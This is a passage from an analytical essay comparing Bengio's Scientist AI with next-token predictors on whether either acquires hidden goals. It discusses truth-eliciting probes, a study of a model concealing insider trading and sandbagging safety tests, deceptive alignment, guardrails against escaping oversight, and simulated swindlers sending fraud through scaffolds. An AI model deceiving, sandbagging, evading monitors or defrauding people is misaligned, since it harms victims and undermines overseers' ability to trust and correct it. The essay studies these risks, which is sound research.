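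Even if Assumption 4.10 is true, it may not be enough. The best theory of medical writing surely contains both the facts and the doctors' opinions, since the facts influence the opinions. The assumption doesn't settle which of the two corresponds to a plain sentence typed by a user. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalising complex reporters and found a counterexample. If the model's picture of the world is far more complicated than a human's, translating it may take more bits than simulating the human, and the penalty then favours a reporter that simulates the human.

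Directly observed facts provide a firmer anchor, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could not do without some verified claims. These can be about almost any subject. A theorem, for example, teaches the network what the factual form of a sentence means, and the network can then apply that meaning to unrelated subjects, such as psychology, even where nobody has verified anything. Bengio considers computer programs the most important source of verified claims because anyone can run a program and record its output.

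Another advantage of programs is that people often cannot tell what a long one will output, so its result separates the truth from what a human would conclude. Verified facts help more the more often they do this. Suppose experts are wrong about one claim in twenty. Two hundred verified facts chosen at random would include about ten that contradict the experts, and a variable that meant "experts would conclude this" would fail on all ten. If the facts were instead included because experts had endorsed them, none would contradict the experts. A pipeline that admits well-established scientific conclusions into factual syntax, as in LawZero's smoking example, adds facts of this less useful kind.

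Even with well-chosen facts, a network could learn that the factual form means the truth in computing but expert opinion in history, and nothing in the history data would contradict this. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that this will not happen. Their Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough contextualized data and computation, the network will have what they call semantic coverage. This means that it will not confidently exclude the intended reading of a sentence unless the data require it, and will express any remaining doubt about the meaning as uncertainty in its answer. Suppose a sentence has a probability of 0.05 if it is about the world and 0.95 if it is about expert opinion, and the evidence supports both readings equally. The answer should then be 0.5, and a guardrail would block an action that was given such a probability of being safe.

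When the interviewer asked how the transfer from the hard sciences to psychology might fail, Bengio described this mild kind of failure, in which the system is unsure and gives probabilities far from zero and one. A human simulator would instead answer 0.95, because the experts are sure.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) want developers to test these assumptions with minimal pairs, which are questions that differ in a single respect. For example, the predictor should assign a probability near one to "The Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth accelerates upward" and near zero to "The Earth accelerates upward". Other tests would compare paraphrases, translations, contradictions and entailments, or use the factual form for kinds of statement that appeared in the training data mostly as communication acts.

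The table compares how three faulty readings of the factual form would do on such tests.

| What the variable stands for | Flat Earth pair | Paraphrases and translations | Claims on which experts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the truth | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Whatever the source asserted | Fails | Passes | Fails when the source repeats the error |
| What an informed human would conclude | Passes | Passes | Fails |

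Minimal pairs are well worth running because they would catch the cruder errors with little effort. Only the last kind of test exposes the human simulator, and it requires testers who know the truth where informed people would get it wrong. They could use program outputs or unpublished experimental results. If no human can check a question, such as whether a new type of AI system would be safe to release, testers have no known answer to compare with the model's.

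Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that the two assumptions need empirical validation and that their design only partly mitigates the challenge of eliciting latent knowledge. They emphasise that a network might still have internal representations that no sentence expresses. Bengio said much the same to 80,000 Hours, but added that questions in natural language would at least get honest answers. That claim depends on the sentences having their intended meaning, which is the point in dispute.

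### Recovering truth from models trained on text

The interviewer challenged this contrast by noting that current language models mostly reject conspiracy theories, however often people repeat them, so perhaps they already represent what is true and merely fail to report it. Bengio agreed that they probably do, because reasoning about the actual state of the world improves prediction, and pointed instead to biases that most of the population shares. If a next-token predictor already represents what is true, one could try to extract that information. Success would narrow the gap between the two designs, and the Scientist AI would probably face the same obstacles.

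Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do this without labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answered yes and one answered no, and recorded the network's internal activity on both. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to give the two statements probabilities that added up to one and were not both near one half. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. But the training uses only the relation between a statement and its negation, so the researchers had to decide afterwards which end of the probe's scale meant true and which meant false.

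Other features come in opposite pairs too. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can satisfy the same conditions while tracking an arbitrary feature. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice into the prompts, they found that the probe could track Alice's opinion. The misreading in which "x is true" stands for "a certain author asserts x" therefore arose in real networks.

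*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) obtained much better results from a richer notion of coherence. The method searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that are free of contradictions, then fine-tunes the model on them. On questions that invite common misconceptions and on checking solutions to mathematical problems, this worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels. That result is encouraging for Bengio's argument that coherence across many statements tends to single out the truth. The researchers also tried a concept with no special place in the model's training, an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, and the method did no better than chance. The method finds whatever distinction is most prominent in the network, which was correctness in the first two tests but might be popular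 opinion on a subject where people share a mistake.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on prompts without Bob, where the models answered correctly, and applied them to prompts with Bob. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75 per cent when the test questions were harder than the ones used to train it. The Scientist AI needs roughly this kind of transfer, from subjects with verified answers to subjects without them. But the researchers had planted the errors, and the models had learned the correct answers alongside them. If an error pervades the training text, the network may contain no correct answer to recover.

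Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest behaviour by Llama 3.3 70B, a model further trained as an assistant, and tested them in situations where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of ordinary conversations raised a false alarm, the best probe caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. Detecting that a model is misleading someone is also different from detecting that a sincere answer is false.

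These results and the truth signals that Ravfogel and colleagues found in small transformers make it hard to argue that next-token prediction produces only imitation. Text-trained networks contain usable information about what is true, and researchers can often extract it with some labelled facts. The results do not yet distinguish truth from well-informed opinion, because researchers scored nearly all of them against answers that well-informed people already accept.

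### Tests of contextualized training

LawZero has not published a test of contextualized training. Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave empirical validation of contextualization to future work, and in his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio mostly describes planned experiments.

One plan is to train models with fewer than ten billion parameters from scratch on contextualized data, and to compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size, trained on the same underlying data. If the pairs differed only in the training objective and the form of the data, this would directly test the view that the difference lies in what is predicted. The other plan is to take an existing pretrained model, preferably one that has not gone through reinforcement learning, and fine-tune it on the Scientist AI objective. Bengio hopes to see deception fall steadily as the fine-tuning continues. This plan is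 cheaper and would produce a more capable model, but it gives up the mathematical guarantees, which require a network that did not start out as a language model. Its results would also be harder to interpret. Pretraining on ordinary text already creates some internal representation of truth, as the probing experiments show, so an improvement in honesty might come from better access to that representation, in which case it would be weak evidence of what contextualized data would produce by themselves.

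Bengio reported that in early work, benchmark scores fell when the team fine-tuned open models on anything at all, probably because the developers had fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks. It would therefore be hard to attribute a drop in scores after training on contextualized data to the new objective. Honesty is also hard to measure, since most tests of it compare a model's answers with what the testers believe, and a human simulator would get full marks.

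## The view that neither predictor has goals of its own

Perhaps a network can predict a swindler's next sentence without wanting the victim's money, just as a weather model can forecast a flood without favouring one. The case for contextualization rests on the opposite assumption, that a predictor which imitates people takes on some of their goals. If that assumption is wrong, the argument from a unique optimum clears both the next-token predictor and the Scientist AI of hidden goals, and the danger lies in what people do with the output.

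### What counts as a preference

Bengio and colleagues (2025) make part of this case themselves. They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ability to act on the world). In their view, an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. By their definition, a goal-directed agent "breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one environmental outcome to another". A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, is not goal-directed if it is trained with the usual negative log loss, but it does have a preference if developers artificially give one category twice the weight of another.

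Suppose one in ten scans of a certain kind shows a tumour. Under the usual loss, the best answer for such a scan is a probability of 0.10. If the loss on tumours counts double, the best answer rises to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, although the evidence is the same.

Next-token pretraining uses the usual loss, which weights each continuation only by how often it occurs. This is why Bengio and colleagues concede that a base model "is not goal-directed" and liken the Scientist AI to it in this respect. By their definition, the two designs may differ in honesty, but neither has a preference about outcomes.

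The definition leaves a gap, though, because the text can carry a goal forward even if the network does not. Bengio and colleagues add that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state that keeps track of it. A base model has no lasting memory of its own, but a program adds each sampled token to the model's input. Once a character in the text has announced a plan, the plan is part of every later input.

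### A simulator and its characters

The pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, used a comparison with physics in *Simulators* (2022) to explain how goals can appear in a model's output without belonging to the model. The same physical laws govern how people move and how stones fall, and nobody attributes people's plans to the laws. A next-token predictor, which janus calls a simulator, corresponds to the laws, the prompt to the starting conditions, and repeated sampling to the passage of time. The characters that then appear, which janus calls simulacra, are simulated agents that may plan, lie and persuade.

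When a system is trained by reinforcement learning to win a game, there is no need to distinguish the network from the player, because the two usually have the same goal. A base model, however, does not share the goals of the characters it writes. It can write both sides of a quarrel, drop a character when the scene ends, and write a villain's defeat as readily as a victory, because villains in stories often lose. If the network shared the villain's goal, it would favour the victory. janus derives the essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" from such cases. The thesis holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability.

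janus also points out that the network generates no text during pretraining, so training gives it no direct incentive to control its prompt.

Earlier writers on AI safety had debated whether agents, genies (which carry out orders) or oracles (which answer questions) would be safest. Scott Alexander explains in *Janus Simulators*, an introduction to janus's essay, that janus saw language models as none of these. The Scientist AI is much closer to an oracle, but its defenders rely on the same distinction between a predictor and the agents it predicts. Bengio and colleagues (2026) write that the posterior "may contain latent models of malicious agents without being one". It would be hard to accept this for the posterior but reject it for the text distribution merely because the agents there write text.

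The pseudonymous writer porby's *FAQ* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a system is goal agnostic if none of its behaviour amounts to an unconditional preference about the world outside it. Given the opening of a general's diary, a base model writes in favour of victory, and given the enemy's diary, it writes in favour of the general's defeat, so both preferences depend on the prompt. Dependence on circumstances is not enough to make a system goal agnostic, because people's preferences also depend on their upbringing, and people still have them. A digital copy of a person would not become goal agnostic if its operator restarted it whenever it formed an unwelcome preference, because the copy would still have preferences for the operator to override.

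A process inside the network need not have an aim of its own behind all the characters, just as a data centre that can run any program need not have purposes of its own behind the programs. The analogy is imperfect, since engineers understand data centres much better than they understand trained networks. But if a separate aim pulled the predictions away from the text, it would raise the loss, and further training would tend to remove it. An internal process that survived would most likely aim at getting the current token right, which gives it little reason to care about distant events.

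This reasoning covers only aims that affect the predictions during training. An aim that stayed inactive until after training would not raise the loss, so janus describes GPT as a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning only if the network has no such aim.

### Imitation and human extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue in more detail for a narrower conclusion, that imitation is probably not an extinction risk. Michael Cohen also co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 Scientist AI papers, which propose an alternative to imitation.

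Cohen and Hutter's basic argument concerns an advanced system trained to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, while training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from one. Their argument depends on the optimum being the behaviour of people who have never ended the world, whereas the argument from a unique optimum works whatever the optimum contains.

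A fair objection is that no human has ever had unlimited power, so the historical record can't show what people would do with it. Some would surely use it to subjugate everyone else. But Cohen and Hutter need only the weaker claim that few would go on to allow extinction, and that seems right. Their conclusion therefore leaves out almost everything else that a malicious person might do, including fraud, blackmail and propaganda, which an accurate imitator of humans could also do.

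An earlier theorem has the same limitation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied an imitator that can hand decisions back to the person it is imitating, and does so less often as it learns. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting has an upper bound. This is a strong guarantee if the person is trustworthy, but it doesn't cover fraud if the "person" is everyone who has ever posted online, because fraud was not unlikely to begin with.

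Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that an imitator could be catastrophic. One, which they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that predicting very well requires deciding what to think about, and that the process making these decisions has the goal of accuracy. Since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, that process would try to take control of the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the process would try this only if it believed that its choices affect the world. Its choices have only had effects inside a computation that ended with a prediction, so the simplest model of its choices that fits this experience includes no effects outside the computation.

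Cohen and Hutter accept that a good predictor of people has to understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on. They deny that this is enough for choosing between actions, because an agent also has to work out what would follow from actions it does not take. A description of the Earth includes only what actually happens, so a rule connecting hypothetical choices to events on Earth would add complexity that nothing in the predictor's experience supports.

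Another of the six matters equally for the posterior. Paul Christiano suggested that one theory that fits the data is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data, hoping that a predictor will take the theory seriously and repeat whatever they broadcast next. They could then insert a harmful output at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from some range of important and exploitable worlds, and that a theory on which the data simply come from a world in that range is shorter because it leaves out the beings. The Scientist AI's designers make a similar reply about theories with hidden directives. If Cohen and Hutter's reply succeeds, it protects both predictors.

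David Krueger argues that "achieve this optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve this as a human would". An imitator that learned the simpler description might pursue the aim by every available means. Cohen and Hutter answer that a network has to fit all its training data. A theory that people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few would be cumbersome, and no human has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task.

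Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, a possibility that Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019, in which an agent inside the network imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal after release. They object that such an agent would need to believe in a world that continues after the next adjustment of the network, although nothing it does in training depends on that belief. They also argue that the agent would be useless in training, because some other part of the network has to work out what a human would do and the agent only approves the result. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training would gradually remove the agent. They say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the network.

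None of this applies to agents that developers train from an imitator by reinforcement learning. A common precaution is to penalise such an agent for straying too far from the base model's predictions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues found that this penalty does not reliably keep the agent safe if the base model is a Bayesian predictor.

### Training that ignores consequences

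Bengio and colleagues (2026) also express the lack of a stake in outcomes mathematically. They require consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor for the effects its deployed answers would have. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of releasing its own answers. But developers must not release several versions and keep the one that led to better results. They may add the observed results of an answer to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

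Suppose we exchange the possible futures with one another in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Formally, a predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives each exchanged event the probability it gave the original, for every such exchange. The posterior has this property (Proposition 5.3) because it is a ratio of two prior probabilities, and the exchange changes neither.

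Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor's published forecast for a rise is between 0.25 and 0.75, it becomes the actual probability of a rise. A predictor that favoured 10 could push the number there by forecasting rises below 10 and falls above it. But up and down are symmetric in this setting, so a consequence-invariant predictor that gives a rise a probability of 0.7 when the number is 3 must give it a probability of 0.3 when the number is −3. It therefore can't push towards 10 from both places.

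Bengio and colleagues point out two limits to this protection. A predictor could push towards zero from both sides without breaking the symmetry, because zero is its own mirror image. The condition also doesn't apply to two outcomes if the past already makes one more probable than the other, because no permitted exchange swaps them.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training ends at the posterior, but a network might be dangerous before it gets there. Theorem 5.26 concerns this possibility. Developers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and place a guardrail between the predictor and its users. The guardrail withholds an output when the predicted added risk of harm is too high. A predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that pass the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the event by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers. The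 log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and an increase of one takes a risk of 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent.

Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Two quantities matter:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are still random.
- C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training raises that share within a band.

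At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. This is because the probability is an average of the dangerous shares in each band, and none of those shares exceeds this product. For example, if no band begins with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

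Almost all the difficulty is in showing that R_shell and C_bad are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In one of their examples, a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if the guardrail approves 100 damaging replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C_bad to be moderate because training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors.

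Bengio and colleagues present independence between errors as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume it. It is a poor guide to real networks, because a single mistaken tendency, such as underrating harm that builds up slowly, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. They acknowledge a version of this problem, in which harmful errors lie along directions where networks can vary widely with little increase in loss. Nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value is too low, but they could not certify one by themselves. The theorem is therefore most useful as a list of conditions that have to hold.

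### The same premises applied to text pretraining

Bengio and colleagues do not apply their safety argument to next-token pretraining, so the comparison below extends their reasoning. Here, a text predictor is "dangerous" if releasing its sampled text would raise the risk of the harmful event by more than the limit, compared with releasing nothing.

| Premise | Scientist AI | Next-token pretraining |
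|---|---|---|
| The loss has a single minimum | Required | Holds for passages that can occur |
| Training gets no signal from the effects of deployed answers | Required | Holds for a fixed corpus |
| The data are a neutral record | Assumed | Doubtful |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued, not proved | Plausible for extinction, false for fraud |
| Training does not favour dangerous predictors of equal loss | Argued from the missing signal | The same argument applies |
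| The optimum is safe when deployed | Assumed, with a guardrail | Doubtful for unfiltered samples |

The premise about training signals applies almost unchanged to next-token predictors, because the later effects of a network's output on readers can't change its loss on a fixed corpus. If a company kept whichever version its users liked best, that would make the premise false, but as much for a Scientist AI as for a next-token predictor.

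The formal property has a counterpart for next-token predictors. If a rearrangement of texts leaves the probability of every text unchanged, it also leaves every next-token probability unchanged, for the same reason as in Proposition 5.3. But people write more stories in which a machine resists being switched off than stories in which it prepares a tax return, so swapping the two would change the probabilities, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. A higher probability in a posterior expresses a belief that an outcome is more likely, but when a program samples from a text distribution, a higher probability for a continuation makes the program more likely to act that way.

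It is harder to assume that the data are neutral. Suppose a fraudster tries a thousand letters, and the one that brings in money circulates in a hundred copies while the others appear once each. An optimal next-token predictor gives the successful letter a hundred times the probability of any other. The letter was selected for its consequences, but this happened before training began, so a rule about training does not exclude it. The Scientist AI could explain the hundred copies by the letter's success, much as it could explain the copies of the Flat Earth FAQ.

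How rare dangerous predictors are depends on the harm considered. For the Scientist AI, a dangerous predictor has to depart from the posterior in many coordinated ways. If the harm is widespread fraud, a text predictor has to depart from its optimum to be safe, because matching human text includes writing competent fraudulent letters. Nearly every predictor with a very low loss would then be dangerous if somebody released its samples unfiltered and in bulk. R_shell would be close to one, and since C_bad can't be less than one, the theorem would be uninformative. For human extinction, the original reasoning still holds, because no human text has caused it and a predictor would have to deviate from the text in a long, coordinated pattern. This agrees with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion.

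The last premise, that the optimum is safe when deployed, makes the most difference. Bengio and colleagues do not prove it even for the posterior. In Remark 5.28 they call it an additional assumption, because the risks from many individually acceptable releases could add up. A thousand answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.001 might raise them by one in total. If the assumption holds, enough computing power makes the Scientist AI safe whether or not C_bad is small, since the predictor approaches a posterior that is itself safe behind the guardrail.

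Similarly, as a text predictor improves, its safety approaches that of unfiltered human writing. More training would not remove the frauds, just as it would not remove the false answers that follow "only make true statements".

The two optima also respond in opposite ways to signs of a malicious agent. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the evidence pointed to such an agent, the posterior would give a high probability to the harm it causes, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. If the opening of a letter suggests that a swindler wrote it, a text predictor gives a higher probability to the rest of the swindle. Developers could put a guardrail around a text predictor too, but they would have to get the estimates of harm from another source, because a text predictor asked whether a letter is harmful gives the probabilities of replies somebody might write.

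The premises about training mostly still hold for text prediction, but the premises about what the optimum contains mostly do not. The parallel supports the claim that pretraining gives a network no reason to acquire a stake in the world, but not the claim that the network's samples are safe.

### Harm from a goal that nobody owns

If a model's text swindles a pensioner, the pensioner loses the money whether the goal belongs to the network, to a simulated swindler or to no one. janus raises this objection in *Simulators*, asking "aren't actions what ultimately matter?", and cites another essay's point that a model's outputs can amount to those of an agent that kills people even if the model doesn't care about consequences. The reply is that the relation between network and agent still matters, because it determines how and why such agents appear. A goal in the network could shape its output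 under every prompt, while a simulated agent lasts only as long as the text that sustains it. Agents in separate conversations share no purpose unless their prompts supply one.

Cohen and Hutter answer two arguments of this kind. One, which they find in a story by Gwern Branwen, is that an imitator might come to treat its own output as the story of an AI taking over the world, and continue it accordingly. They think this would happen only if someone set it up deliberately. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the text would not contain a plan that works.

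Yudkowsky's other argument is that a network able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan, and might use that ability for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that accurate imitation needs only human-level planning, and that making a plan doesn't carry it out. Suppose part of the network works out which emails and payments would get a computer factory built. The factory gets built only if something sends the emails and makes the payments, and imitating human planning gives the network no reason to do either.

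Both replies are persuasive about a base model that isn't connected to anything. They are weaker once the model is part of a scaffold, which is ordinary code that chooses the model's questions, uses its answers and may take actions. A scaffold that sends whatever emails the model writes supplies the missing step from text to action, and a swindle takes no more planning ability than a human author has.

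The reply about human authors also assumes that imitation stops at human ability. Bengio and colleagues (2025), including Cohen, doubt this. A language model learns from almost all written sources rather than from one person. With software tools, fast search and many communicating copies, a system built on imitation could make and carry out plans that no individual could. In janus's thesis, too, only the model's power limits the skill of the agents it simulates. At the exact optimum, Cohen and Hutter are right about any passage that people actually write. But human text contains almost nothing like a work log from a system far more capable than any human, so the loss barely constrains what a network predicts after a prompt in that form.

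porby does not claim that goal agnosticism makes a system safe to release. The *FAQ* calls misuse, accidental as well as intentional, "an extreme concern", and recommends treating the core capabilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons. One commenter added that a really powerful system of this kind could also escape control by accident. Bengio and colleagues (2026) set a similar limit to their own guarantees, which do not prevent anyone from using the Scientist AI as part of an agent.

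Whether this view answers the original question therefore depends on whether the system is the predictor alone or also includes the program that uses its output. If a hidden goal has to be an aim that nobody gave the system, a next-token predictor by itself may well have none. But a predictor combined with a program that samples a letter from it and sends the letter can serve a swindler's aim that neither the developers nor the users chose. With a Scientist AI that only answers whether statements are true, the corresponding program would have to ask what a swindler would write and then send the answer, so somebody would have had to include the swindler in the question.

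## The view that a unique optimum clears neither

The Scientist AI and next-token predictors can be cleared of hidden goals only if their training objective contains no goals, the trained network does nothing besides predict, and the best possible predictions are harmless once people hear them. Critics doubt the last two conditions. Some of their objections concern real networks and others concern the exact optimum, and some count more against one kind of predictor than the other.

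### What the word "predictor" leaves open

In a comment on the forum post announcing the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a critic disputed their contrast between a chess program, which prefers winning, and a classifier, which has no preferences. One could train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality, then turn it into a chess program by playing the top-graded move. The network would stay the same, and only the label on its outputs would change. The critic added that even a language model is "merely" predicting tokens from one point of view, which tells us very little about the system.

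A later reply in the discussion suggests a behavioral test that would distinguish a classifier from an agent in the chess example. An agent selects its outputs for their results, so those outputs depend on what people will do with them. If the classifier's owner started playing the lowest-graded move every time, a mere classifier would keep giving the same grades and lose, whereas a system that selected its grades to win games would reverse them.

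A next-token predictor passes this test because its probabilities don't depend on what readers will do with its text, though the characters it writes can fail. If the swindler's letter mentions that the pensioner always does the opposite of what people ask, a good continuation has the swindler begging the pensioner not to send money. The Scientist AI would predict the same continuation if someone asked what the swindler would write. But its estimate of whether the sender really needs an operation would not depend on how the pensioner reacts to requests.

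The first person to reply to the critic took care not to speak for Bengio. They argued that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, and the more tightly it couples the system to the world. At one extreme is a system trained on a company's share price, taking many actions a second for years. If it is competent at all, it is almost certainly a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning on current language models is well short of that. At the other extreme is training that scores outputs directly, whatever their effects. An agent could still arise there by accident, but nothing would have selected for it.

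The critic accepted most of this, agreeing that agency is a matter of degree and that the proposal pushes in the right direction. But the critic still thought the paper draws too sharp a line, and predicted that its safeguards would fail against superhuman abilities. For instance, a system that predicts deceptive agents well might apply what it has learned about them to itself.

Both objectives are at the safe end of this scale because they score answers against fixed data. But the reply mentions an exception, supervised learning on the outputs of a system from the dangerous end, and calls it unrepresentative. This exception is the normal case for text prediction, because the text comes from people shaped by evolution, upbringing and experience, all of which favour behaviour that gets results. The Scientist AI would learn from the same writing, presented as records of who said what, so the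 exception applies to it too, though less directly.

Another participant suggested that if agency is useful, a training method that produces less of it may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power might bring some of the agency back. In an extreme case, developers could draw a network's parameters at random until they found a set with a low loss. Few people would consider this safer, even though it involves no gradual training. Nobody in the discussion knew how to estimate the net effect.

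The critic's objection that several world models could fit the data equally well still matters for real networks, because they can't average over all such models as the exact posterior does. In the 2026 design, the system averages over the small set of latent statements that the Explainer proposes. Suppose an action is harmful under 300 of 1,000 equally probable theories, and the average covers only ten of them. Ten theories drawn at random would put the risk at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 about 70% of the time, but ten drawn only from the 700 theories under which the action is harmless would put it at zero.

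In reply to a related worry, Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation which does not support its conclusion makes the system's probabilities inconsistent, and that training penalises this inconsistency. The penalty should catch a bad argument more reliably than a missing one. The critic doubted that people could monitor whether a superintelligent system was using this freedom.

### The same answers from different computations

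In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues against people who dismiss language models as mere predictors. He says the human brain also learns largely by prediction, in its case by predicting its next sensory input. A child learns addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But an adult doing sums isn't trying to predict what a teacher will say.

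The essay's AI example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents the position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating the curves. The next-token loss rewards the right prediction but does not require helices.

This is a good reason not to infer from a network's training task that it does nothing else, but a weaker reason to expect it to have goals. In Alexander's picture, prediction operates inside an outer process, evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction, and human drives could well come from evolution rather than from prediction. For AI, the outer process is the companies' search for profitable designs. If companies kept the training recipes behind their best-selling models, this search could select either kind of predictor for the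 effects of its answers.

The unique optimum determines a network's answers but not how it computes them, and real networks don't quite reach that optimum, so an inner goal could still affect their answers. This is one reason the 2026 paper calls the Bayesian target "alone" insufficient.

The paper answers that a dangerous inner optimiser would have to appear in the Explainer's explanations or maintain a coordinated pattern of errors on safety questions, and theorem 5.26 is meant to bound the probability of such a pattern. The paper also requires training to give a minimum weight to the questions the guardrail relies on. If that weight were 1 per cent and a network answered one such question in a thousand falsely, the errors would affect one hundred-thousandth of the training weight. That is a small share, but next-token pretraining sets no minimum, so passages that matter for safety get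 whatever weight their frequency in the corpus gives them, however small.

### Strategic agents inside the exact posterior

More computing power would bring a network closer to the optimum, but that would not help if agents influenced the exact posterior itself. Paul Christiano raised this worry in a 2016 argument about beings who broadcast the data, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out that argument.

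The Solomonoff prior is an idealised prior over all computer programs. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length, and the probability of a string of symbols is the total weight of the programs that print it. The prior forecasts the next symbol by comparing the probabilities of the string with each possible continuation. The Scientist AI's prior also gives more weight to shorter descriptions. The 2026 paper likewise treats theories as programs and gives each a nonzero probability, so it excludes none in advance.

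You can't tell from a program's length how long it takes to run or how it reaches its answer. Xu illustrates this with an imaginary version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest version of most programs in this language is ordinary Python inside quotation marks, plus a command that runs the quoted text. If the new language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, these programs would not benefit from it.

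Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the surroundings. Others simulate the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and pick out the typing. Another simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have simulated ours and broadcast what the person types. Although this last program is roundabout, the other universe may have simpler physics, and the program doesn't need to specify which events elsewhere are worth predicting because the inhabitants can work that out.

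The inhabitants also have a motive. If they realise that programs describing their universe carry weight in forecasts made elsewhere, they can gain influence there by broadcasting correct predictions until somebody is about to act on one, and then changing it.

Xu roughly estimates that the rules of the Game of Life, a simple grid world in which complex patterns develop, take about 4 bytes to specify. A starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life takes perhaps 8 more, and specifying which cell to read takes 2. Describing the circumstances of an important decision based on the prior would take at least a million bytes, so adding the inhabitants makes the description only slightly longer. The inhabitants can also concentrate on places where influence is worth having. Xu guesses that these are one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand within those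 universes. Multiplied together, these guesses give the inhabitants' predictions an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

The reply in the 2025 paper, that hidden directives take extra bits to encode, doesn't address this version of the argument. Xu points out that the program contains a simple universe, not the plan to deceive, which comes from the reasoning of beings who evolve there. Cohen and Hutter's reply, that leaving out the beings would give a shorter theory, is more relevant. It depends on whether the beings' knowledge of which worlds matter can be written down more briefly without them, and nobody has shown whether it can.

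Another reply is that simulating other universes takes a lot of resources, which the beings might prefer to use on things they value directly. Xu answers that one simulation could give them influence in many universes. Beings with opposed aims might also cancel one another out, but they could avoid this by each intervening with only a small probability. If a hundred civilisations each intervened with a probability of 1 per cent, each could expect a hundredth of the gains.

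Mathematics also limits how much the beings could lie. Suppose their theory starts 30 bits ahead of an honest one. Each time they halve the probability of what actually happens, they lose one bit, so thirty such distortions would use up the lead, as would a single lie that gives the truth a probability of one in a billion. After that the honest theory overtakes theirs. This limit protects a forecaster that keeps learning from its mistakes and never faces a decision where one lie is enough for the beings' purposes. But the Scientist AI's posterior rests on a fixed body of data, so a lie told after training would not reduce the theory's lead until the next training run, unless users included the outcome in later questions.

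Bengio and colleagues (2026) expect that if a malicious agent dominated the posterior's explanation of the data, people could discover it by asking for explanations, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. Both safeguards work well against a criminal gang or a rogue AI within our world. They work less well in Christiano's scenario, because the beings there determine everything the theory predicts, including harm. If they wanted a dangerous action to go ahead, the theory would predict a low risk of harm from it.

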